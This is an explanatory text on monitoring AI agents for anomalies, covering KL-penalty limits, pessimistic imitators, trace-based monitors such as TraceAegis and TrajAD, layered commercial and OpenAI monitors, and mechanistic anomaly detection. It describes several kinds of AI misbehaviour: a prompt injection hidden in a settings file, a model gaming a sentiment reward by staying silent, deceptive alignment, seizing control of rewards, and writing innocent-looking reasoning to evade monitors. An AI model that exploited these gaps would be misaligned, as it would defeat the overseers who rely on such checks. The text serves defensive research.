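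On the real robot, a detector with thresholds based on familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run in the new conditions, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they deserved a flag. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a designer who has such runs no longer faces an unknown situation.

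In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. They trained a simulated arm to carry a box to a target using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then changed the task in five ways, ran each version 100 times and counted a run as dangerous if the arm dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimeters. Of the 500 altered runs, 302 were not dangerous.

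For each dangerous run, they also found the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented the drop. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came by then. The best of their three detectors compares each new state with a learned prediction of it:

| Change | Runs with a dangerous drop | AUROC for noticing the change | Dangerous runs detected in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
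| Box twice as long, wide and high | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The detector separated altered runs from ordinary ones very well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Within the altered runs, it detected 65% of the dangerous ones in time, averaged over the five changes, and raised false alarms in 81% of the others. This comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because an alarm at any time in a harmless run counts against it. Freezing the arm could also have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box. Even so, an alarm in these tests was good evidence of a change but almost no evidence that the change was dangerous. Haider and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection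 "overly sensitive but not very specific".

### A price on departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models often apply a similar constraint during training. In the standard recipe, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, they first train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. They then adjust the language model's policy π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

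where π_ref is a reference policy, often a version of the model that has learned to imitate good replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may learn replies that exploit the reward model's errors. The KL divergence is the average, over replies that π produces, of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). It is the expected sum of the same quantity over the individual words or word fragments in the reply.

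KL divergence has a safety advantage over total variation distance because it becomes infinite if a system gives any probability to something the reference policy would never do. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so a 1% limit on it would let a system cause, 1% of the time, a disaster that the reference policy would never cause.

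The weakness of a KL penalty is that harmful actions are usually improbable under the reference policy, not impossible. Suppose an email agent's reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing a supplier's bank details at some point in a session. A new policy that always does this, and otherwise acts as the reference policy would in such a session, has a divergence of

log(1 / 0.000001) ≈ 13.8 nats

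A seemingly strict limit of 0.05 nats per step allows a total of 50 nats over 1,000 steps, more than three times what the fraud requires. That is enough to allow even a course of action with a chance of about one in 5 × 10²¹. Like a density score, the penalty also doesn't measure harm, so an equally rare but harmless action would receive the same penalty.

A penalty without a fixed budget has the same weakness, as one can see from a formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives for the best policy:

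π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

If β = 0.1 and the one-in-a-million action earns 1 more unit of reward R than every other action, its probability rises to about 2%. If it earns 2 more units, its probability rises to 99.8%. The penalty therefore protects against a harmful action only if the reward model doesn't overrate that action by much, although developers added the penalty because they expected such errors.

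### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

So far the reference policy has stood for behavior that people trust, but in practice it is a model that learned to imitate trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the constraint much weaker. Suppose the trusted people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual training measure, since the divergence of the people's policy from the imitator's is only 0.01 nats. A new system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people's policy.

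Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before and is happening now, and let U be the reward function. Then for any reward target v below the highest achievable, there is a policy that expects to exceed v and has a total divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

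K(U) + K(E) + K(n) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, n is v times the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the people with an alternative that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking behavior, so no data from before E can distinguish the two. If the alternative's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 1/2^Δ as much weight as the original. The imitator therefore assigns at least that much probability to reward-seeking after E, and a system can switch to reward-seeking using at most Δ bits. If Δ were 20, the imitator would assign this behavior a probability of about one in a million, and the switch would again use about 13.9 nats.

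A real program for finding high-reward policies would be much longer than 20 bits, but its length adds to the divergence only once, however long the system runs. If the program took 2,000 bits, the switch would add about 1,386 nats, and a limit of 0.05 nats per step would allow that much after about 28,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per step.

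More training data helps very little. The amount of data affects the bound only through E, because simple events become harder to find once many of them have happened. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

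The theorem shows that a system could obtain nearly maximal reward with only modest divergence. To argue that this would be harmful, the researchers rely on earlier arguments rather than the theorem. Those arguments hold that a very capable system could get the most reward by seizing control of how people reward it. Because the theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, the researchers also looked for a similar effect in a real model.

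They used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second copy, which played the teacher, was trained by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation (tokens are words or parts of words). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the sentiment software gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used much of the teacher's budget, but further silence used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

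A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a chance of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence, though they did not check. When they made the conversation longer but kept the same total divergence budget, the divergence per token fell, yet empty replies became more common with the 20-nat budget and no less common with the 10-nat budget. GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, rated the original Mixtral's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

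This is fairly good evidence that a small KL budget can allow a lasting change if the new behavior is simple. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

### Asking for help instead

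The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses about what an accountant would do with an odd invoice:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
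| Pay it | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Query it | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| Change the bank details | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found the hypotheses equally plausible would give the fraud a 0.5% chance, which a reward-seeking system could amplify. If one of the hypotheses in the set describes the accountant correctly, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the accountant would, so a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as a limit on divergence from the accountant.

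Requests for help become rarer with experience. The proposal relies on an earlier theorem, which shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. Using several ordinary models as the hypotheses might be a start, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all omit the same possibility.

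*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different design, in which the agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a huge loss, −L. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident in familiar situations. In a new situation it can't rule out the loss, so it predicts a lower value, and if that value falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The mentor has to know something safe to do but need not recognize every danger. If L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to bring about a given simple event. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, so protecting against complicated events requires an enormous L.

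This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen concede that it might create a successor without the handcuffs. They say the agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones. It may be unable to achieve something that is beyond all the mentors.

### What a rule of precedent gives up

Some developers already think that keeping a model close to a reference policy restricts training too much. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length before answering, drops the KL penalty because such models change a great deal during training. It bases rewards on software checks of final answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that dropped the penalty and two that kept it and still reported substantial gains. In one comparison it covers, the penalty kept a model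 so close to its reference that its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

As a compromise, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. This has the same weakness as an updated record of normal behavior. Suppose the chance of a harmful action rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, then to one in ten, and then to certainty, with a new reference after each stage. The penalties for the three stages are about 0.006, 0.37 and 2.3 nats, while the penalty for the same overall change against the original reference would be 13.8 nats.

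Distance from the reference policy is not harmful in itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to give cautious estimates. Removing the KL penalty made results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with the cautious one, even though the policy moved far from its reference. Where developers can improve the reward, they may not need to limit novelty so tightly.

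A strict limit could exclude results like one from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)). The model constructed sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof, which they checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), their coauthor Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

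Whether the proof was unusual depends on what one compares. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work in number theory, so scoring each step separately might have revealed little that was strange. But they think perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, and the proof used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, while Erdős's construction used only one. If a reference policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing this proof, a policy that always wrote it would have a divergence of 20.7 nats. A policy that always committed an equally rare fraud would have the same divergence, so any limit strict enough to rule out the fraud would also have ruled out the proof. Detectors that use a model's internals can have similar trouble with good new plans.

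Mathematicians could accept this novelty because they could check the proof before anyone relied on it. A finance office may not learn that its agent has changed a supplier's bank details until the supplier complains of not being paid. The office also has little need for new ways of handling invoices, so it could reasonably restrict the agent to actions with precedent and have a person handle the exceptions. The same rule would deny a laboratory seeking new proofs or drugs much of the benefit it hoped for from AI, so the laboratory would do better to focus on checking the results.

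## Monitors that compare an AI agent's actions with its past

A finance office that wants its email agent to follow precedent needs software to check whether each action has a precedent. The software works from a trace, which is a log of the agent's steps in order. A trace shows which tools the agent called, the inputs (or arguments) it gave them, and the results. It may also show how long each step took and how much it cost to run the underlying language model. Some traces include the reasoning the model wrote before each step, but a company that uses someone else's agent often can't see that reasoning.

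### From a trace to a score

One simple score measures how rarely each step followed the previous one in the log. Suppose that after reading an invoice, the email agent looked up the supplier 90% of the time and scheduled a payment immediately 2% of the time. The score is the negative natural log of each share, which is 0.1 for the look-up and 3.9 for the immediate payment.

This score ignores arguments, so a payment to a fraudster's account gets the same score as a payment to the supplier. If the monitor also records that 99.5% of payments go to an account already on file, a payment to a new account adds −log 0.005 ≈ 5.3 to the score.

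The monitor then has to combine the step scores into one score for the session. Averaging dilutes a single bad step, since a step that scores 5.3 adds less than 0.03 to the average over 200 steps. Using the highest score avoids this, but then long sessions raise more false alarms. If one ordinary step in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 18% chance of raising an alarm. Designers can set a separate threshold for each session length, or cut sessions into short pieces and judge each piece.

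### Learning the usual order of tools

*TraceAegis*, from the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group, splits traces of an agent's tool calls into pieces. It is designed for cases where the monitor can't see the agent's prompts or reasoning. The monitor reads only the tool calls, their inputs and their outputs, which it collects from a gateway that all the calls pass through. A trace counts as normal only if it passes both a structural check on the order of the calls and a semantic check on whether they make sense together.

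The main example is an agent that directs patients to clinics. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, then requests recommended departments, then fetches each department's checklist for the visit. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs two checklists, and the agent may fetch them in either order.

*TraceAegis* assigns each tool a level based on where it appears in past traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level. The software then splits the patient's trace into two units, one ending in orthopedics and the other in psychiatry, so a combination of departments doesn't raise an alarm merely because it is new.

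A language model then writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics", and merges similar rules into one, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics". When a new trace arrives, the software checks whether each of its units has occurred before (the structural check). If so, a language model checks whether the conditions in the matching rule hold (the semantic check). A trace in which the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry passes the structural check, because other patients have taken that route, but should fail the semantic check.

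The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal traces followed new and malicious sequences, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half followed familiar sequences with a wrong connection between steps, as in the back pain example.

They compared *TraceAegis* with language models that judged the traces without its rules. The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are true) instead of false alarm rates, but its figures imply a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. That gives these rates for the two best models:

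| Agent | Model | Detection rate, alone | False alarm rate, alone | Detection rate, with *TraceAegis* | False alarm rate, with *TraceAegis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5.0% | 96% | 3.3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2.0% | 97% | 7.7% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4.0% | 93% | 7.0% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2.3% | 93% | 6.0% |

*TraceAegis* greatly improves detection, especially of wrong connections in familiar sequences. In the purchasing task, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 such traces without *TraceAegis* and 130 with it. But in three of the four comparisons, the false alarm rate rose by a larger factor than the detection rate, so each alarm became weaker evidence of an anomaly. For GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic traces, an alarm multiplied the odds of an anomaly by about 39 without *TraceAegis* and by about 13 with it. Even at 3.3%, the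 lowest false alarm rate with *TraceAegis*, a million mostly harmless sessions a day would produce about 33,000 false alarms.

Splitting the traces is important because, without that step, the software combined visits to gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule. GPT-OSS-120B then flagged normal clinic traces more often (about 74%) than abnormal ones (58%).

The semantic check is also lenient. The researchers instruct the language model to count two sets of conditions as matching if at least one pair of items is similar, even if other items are extra or missing. This makes sense for symptoms, since patients describe the same complaint in different ways. But an invoice could match because the supplier's name is familiar, even if the bank account is new.

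The researchers also tried *TraceAegis* on a technology company's working agent, which looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers hid instructions in a settings file that the agent would fetch from a public code repository. In one attack, these instructions made the agent write its report before running the tests meant to confirm its findings. In another, they replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the sequence of steps. The paper calls this 94.3% accuracy, but it is a detection rate, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for the company's ordinary sessions.

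### Training on damaged traces

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a detector on normal and abnormal traces. Each step in a trace includes the agent's written reasoning, its action and the result. The detector classifies the trace as normal or anomalous and, if it is anomalous, identifies the first bad step, so that the agent can go back to just before that step instead of starting again.

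Collections of agent traces usually contain only successful runs, so the researchers made their own failures. They started with 34,436 traces that a language model had judged to be sound, covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical settings. In each trace they chose a step, usually near the middle, and disturbed it in one of three ways:

- **Task failure.** They inserted a mistake in the reasoning, a wrong tool or an invalid argument.
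- **Inefficiency.** They added a loop or a detour that looks sensible at each step but achieves nothing.
- **Unwarranted continuation.** They made the task impossible, or inserted a message that it was already complete, and had the agent carry on.

A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as if the disturbance had happened. This produced 31,742 usable anomalies, which the researchers paired with their undisturbed originals to make a dataset of 63,484 traces. The researchers had chosen which step to disturb, so they didn't have to label anything by hand. People who checked 500 of the traces agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

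The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% before training. Half the test traces are anomalous, so a score near 82% means the model misclassifies roughly one trace in six. In use, the detector would check a session repeatedly as it grew. If it wrongly flagged 17% of harmless traces and its errors were independent, five checks would interrupt 61% of harmless sessions. In practice the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be too high for a system that stops the agent at every alarm.

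Locating the bad step was harder. Some models scored about 71.5% by guessing a plausible step number without identifying what was wrong, so the researchers also required the detector's description of the error to roughly match the true one. By this stricter measure, TrajAD succeeded 53.8% of the time and the untrained model 5.5%. The experiments do not show whether agents complete more tasks when they return to the step the detector names, which would often be the wrong one.

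The detector worked fairly well on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a version without the simulated physical tasks, then tested it only on those. Its F1 score was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for the version trained on them, but its success at locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. Doubling the model's size did not improve performance, and neither did adding the last 10,000 training examples.

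TrajAD is an anomaly detector only in a loose sense. It learns to separate normal traces from particular kinds of failure, so its designers have in effect chosen a distribution of anomalies, as one does when building a likelihood ratio. It should therefore raise fewer false alarms over harmless novelty than a monitor that only compares actions with past behavior. But there is no particular reason to expect it to detect kinds of failure that are missing from its training data.

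### Do artificial anomalies resemble real danger?

Most of the anomalies in these two studies are mistakes, such as sending a patient with back pain to a psychiatrist or wasting money on a repeated search. These mistakes are not much like fraud or sabotage. If the email agent promptly paid a fraudster's invoice, using the right tools in the right order, it would show none of TrajAD's three kinds of anomaly.

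Artificial anomalies may also be easier to spot than real ones. In the clinic data, normal traces average 4.7 tool calls, malicious ones 3.4 and those with wrong connections 6.6, so a detector that only counted calls might separate some of them. In TrajAD's anomalous traces, a language model wrote everything after the disturbed step, while the normal traces kept their original text. A detector could do well by detecting the change of writer, which happens at exactly the step it has to find. Human reviewers checked that the labels were correct, but that doesn't rule this out. The researchers could test for it by having the same language model rewrite the second half of some normal traces without adding an error.

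The attacks on the technology company's agent are better evidence, because the testers attacked a working agent through a file it normally reads. But they chose attacks that changed the order of steps or the form of the code, which are the kinds of changes *TraceAegis* checks for.

This weakness is common. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of AI agents and rated them on four qualities. Real-world applicability had the lowest average, 2.9 out of 5. Only 4.7% of the papers dealt mainly with weaknesses in how agents act, such as misuse of tools, while about two-thirds dealt with attacks on what agents read. People building monitors that score actions therefore have little research to draw on for realistic tests.

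### Google's two passes

In September 2026 Google was offering selected customers a monitor called Agent Anomaly Detection. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyzes logs and traces separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It therefore reports on a session but doesn't stop it. The traces must include the text of prompts and responses, which gives the monitor much more information than *TraceAegis* has.

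Lightweight statistical models first scan all the traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines only those. This saves money because reading long traces with a language model is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate one incident. That was around $300 for each of the about 1,300 transcripts left by the agents involved, many of them millions of tokens long. Most business sessions are far shorter, but a company may have millions of them.

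*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalog. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule.

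If the catalog had 5,000 items, the agent would make 50 nearly identical calls. If most sessions made only one or two, a statistical model could flag this session without any information about why the user wanted the list. The session might be an annual stock check, or a competitor might be copying the catalog through a stolen account.

To look for signs that the calls were unauthorized, the language model can read the user's request, compare it with the agent's instructions and check whether the calls went beyond them. Google Cloud describes this as telling complex business logic apart from unauthorized action. Another layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments, which in this case would show the agent working steadily through the catalog. If the system flags a problem, it reports a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

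The language model narrows the "semantic gap" that Sommer and Paxson described, because it gives analysts an explanation instead of only reporting that something is rare. But if nothing in the trace or the agent's instructions indicates who may download the full catalog, its explanation rests on a guess. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who says the company is working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business, in ordinary language and fixed rules, and test those definitions on past traffic. For the inventory agent, a customer could then specify that only warehouse managers may list more than 500 items.

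The language model examines only the sessions that the statistical models flag. This reduces false alarms, but the language model can't catch anything the statistical models miss, and it may wrongly clear some harmful sessions they flag. Google Cloud's overview does not give error rates for either pass.

### Looking for described misconduct

Other monitors look for specific harmful acts and need no record of normal behavior. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for events such as running a program that hides messages inside ordinary files, or searching for passwords and private keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* also mentions detection of connections to internet addresses known to be malicious. These detectors can flag a harmful act even if the agent does it every day, and they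 don't flag an event just because it is new, such as the first customer writing in Swahili. However, they miss any harmful act they weren't designed to detect.

Google's anomaly product also uses descriptions. It comes with detectors for categories of risk defined by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. One category is the "rogue agent", which abandons its declared role or deviates from its instructions. Detecting one means comparing the agent's actions with what it was supposed to do, which may differ from what it has usually done.

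AI companies watch their own agents for described misconduct as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system for internal use, with these layers:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.
- **Layer 1** is a reviewer based on a language model.
- **Layer 2** is an AI agent that investigates.
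- **Layer 3** is an automated investigation.

People then respond to what the layers detect, to try to intervene before an incident escalates. A probe takes little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas an investigation can involve reading many files and logs.

In any system of this kind, the company learns little about the sessions that the first layer clears, because the later layers check only the sessions it flags. If the later layers confirm 40 harmful sessions in a month, the first layer could still have missed thousands more.

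The company can fix this by sending a random sample of the unflagged sessions to the later layers. If it sends 1% of them and finds two harmful sessions, it can estimate that the first layer missed about 200. The first layer's detection rate would then be 40 out of 240, or 17%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two sessions. The usual 95% interval runs from about 24 missed sessions to about 720, which puts the detection rate between 5% and 62%. Even so, it would show that the first layer has a serious problem.

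The two harmful sessions are real examples of what the first layer misses. The company could use them to retrain it, and they would be more realistic than disturbances that researchers invent.

Random sampling works poorly for very rare harms. A sample of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one session in 1,000. If a problem affects one session in a million, a company that sampled 3,000 sessions every day for a year would still have about a one in three chance of missing it. The later layers also have to recognize the harm. A language model may label an exploit as routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the experiment that Zhong and colleagues described.

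OpenAI therefore also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and testers' attempts to evade them, and it audits current internal traffic. Its post discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide their actions. If developers trained a model to avoid alarms, it might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, and the monitor would lose one of its best sources of information.

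OpenAI has also tried a way to find failures that nobody listed in advance, which doesn't require defining normal behavior. A post on its alignment blog describes having a model read real conversations for signs in users' reactions, including unconscious ones, that the assistant did something wrong. This should work better for a chatbot than for the email agent, because suppliers may not react to a changed bank account until a payment fails to arrive.

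OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, along with training models to behave well, confining them to isolated computers and blocking some actions outright. *How we measure alignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes monitoring as one of three ways to measure how well models behave, along with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

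### Why normal is harder to define for agents

Security teams disagree about whether they can tell what is normal for an AI agent. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports a survey that asked security professionals how well their organizations could establish and maintain baselines for agents. Nearly half answered "not at all effective", while about two in five answered "very" or "extremely" effective. Abnormal AI, which ran the survey, sells behavioral security software, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The answers are also opinions and are not backed by measured detection rates.

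About 72% of respondents believed their organizations were better prepared to detect strange behavior by a non-human account than by a person, yet 76% kept baselines for people's sign-ins and only about half kept them for AI agents. The term "non-human" may explain part of this apparent conflict, since it includes accounts that only run scheduled backups. A baseline for such an account is easy to build but is little evidence of how well a team could monitor an agent.

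An agent's tasks vary much more. The agents in the *TraceAegis* experiments follow nearly fixed workflows, so about a thousand traces can cover most of what they do. A general-purpose assistant with 20 tools could make about 10 trillion different sequences of ten calls, and a new request may require one it has never used. The assistant may also gather information from systems that the person who assigned the task never opens. Pogorelec notes that to judge whether that is normal, a security team may need to know what the person asked for, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fits the assignment.

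Agents can also be too short-lived to have a history. A software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process had created the agent for a single job. A profile of similar agents could replace the history, as a profile of similar users does for a new user, but only if the team knows what work the agent was doing.

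Even a long-running agent can change suddenly, because its owner may replace the underlying language model. Suppose the old model checked each supplier once before paying, and the finance office installs a new one that checks twice. This is safer, but every payment now differs from the record. If the office adds the new pattern to the record and keeps the old one, a payment with only one check will still count as normal, even though the new model should never make one. *TraceAegis* has this weakness because new traces can add relations between tools to its profile but can never remove old ones.

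The office could instead start a new record by running the new model on several months of old invoices before letting it make payments. This would show most of the model's ordinary behavior, but not how it handles kinds of requests the office has never received. Any mistakes that nobody noticed during the trial would also enter the new record as normal behavior.

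## Detecting unusual reasons inside a model

An agent can leave the same trace whether it acts for a good reason or a bad one. The finance office's email agent might pay an invoice because it matches an order, or because someone hid an instruction to pay it in the attachment. If the tool calls are the same in both cases, a monitor that reads only the calls can't tell them apart. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for the difference in the model's internal processing.

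Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems behave as people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model uses internally but that doesn't appear in its outputs.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the cameras show a fake picture, an accurate model will predict the same image as on a night with no theft.

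The model's calculations should differ between a quiet night and a theft, even when it predicts the same image for both. On a quiet night, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same because the thief built the fake to reflect light in the same way. Christiano argues that the usual explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances don't move them, but in this case a very large disturbance happened to leave identical atoms in the same place. He suggests finding the normal reason for the image in trusted examples, then checking whether it also accounts for each new prediction.

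In the abstract version, f(x) is a number that summarizes the model's output for input x, and E[f] is its average over the training data. For a new input x*, the problem is to find how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that made f vary during training. Suppose f is the probability that the diamond will appear safe, which averages 0.60 in training and is 0.95 for a new security plan. The difference is 0.35. If better locks raised f in training and account for 0.33 of the difference now, the prediction is almost entirely normal. If they account for only 0.05, something new produced the other 0.30.

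An unusual input need not have this effect. The email agent might handle its first message in Swahili with the same internal steps as any other message, but use new steps for an ordinary-looking invoice. Christiano hopes the method would even catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. Such a model's outputs would start to depend on whether misbehaving would succeed, and that dependence should show up as a new reason.

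### Plausibly good reasons

A model may predict a safe-looking diamond for several reasons, and the training data may include some tampering that nobody noticed. The designer therefore can't treat every reason in the training data as good. Christiano's procedure needs only an upper limit, ε, on the share of the effect that bad reasons account for. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training for four reasons:

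| Reason | Share of the cases in which the diamond appears safe |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody touches the diamond | 90% |
| 2. A guard cleans it and puts it back | 8% |
| 3. A dog scares off a thief | 1.5% |
| 4. Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% |

The designer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones account for at most 1% of these cases, so ε = 0.01. Christiano calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect, here 99%. Only two sets qualify: all four reasons (100%), and the set without tampering (99.5%). For a new case, the procedure computes

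score = min over plausibly good sets S of (share of the effect that S explains)

If tampering produced the new image, the set without tampering explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the system raises an alarm. If the dog scared off a thief, both sets fully explain the image, and the score is 1. If an undisturbed diamond accounted for 70% of the effect and tampering for 30%, the score would be 0.7.

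The choice of ε affects which reasons raise an alarm. At ε = 0.02, reasons 1 and 2 alone would be a plausibly good set, so the system would also raise an alarm about the dog. At ε = 0.004, the only plausibly good set would contain all four reasons, and tampering would pass as normal.

When a single reason fully explains a new case, the procedure raises an alarm exactly when that reason's share in training was ε or less. It therefore still detects rarity, but in reasons instead of inputs, and its results depend on how finely the designer divides the reasons, much as a density score depends on coordinates. If the designer split "nobody touches the diamond" into 1,000 equally common kinds of quiet night, each would have a share of 0.09%, and every quiet night would raise an alarm. Christiano gives a similar example with a billion equally important reasons for objects to stay where they are.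 He thinks designers could manage such false alarms by making ε smaller, which requires cleaner training data, or by having the AI choose plans that work for the normal mix of reasons.

Producing the table is the harder problem. Nobody had a method for listing the reasons behind a real model's prediction and measuring each reason's share, and ARC did not yet have a precise definition of an explanation.

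### When a clever defense looks like tampering

Christiano himself raises a more serious objection. Suppose the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and an AI then designs a new trap that stops a real thief. The diamond now appears safe because the trap worked, a reason that never occurred in training, so the procedure flags the trap just as it would flag tampering. A limit on divergence from a reference policy has the same problem with a new mathematical proof.

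He suggests, as partial answers, that an AI could still outperform people while relying on familiar mechanisms, and that to detect deception it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar reason and have someone investigate. His main answer is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for a shared cause of the two readings.

| Event | Why the camera image looks normal | Why the plate reading looks normal | Alarm? |
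|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | The diamond is in place | The diamond is in place | No |
| A new trap stops a thief | The diamond is in place | The diamond is in place | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with both sensors | Tampering with the camera | Tampering with the plate | Yes |

The effect to explain is now that both sensors look normal together. As before, the procedure considers sets of reasons that explain at least 1 − ε of this effect in training. Each set must also explain each sensor's reading separately in the new case. Among the sets that pass, it picks the one that least explains why the two readings agree.

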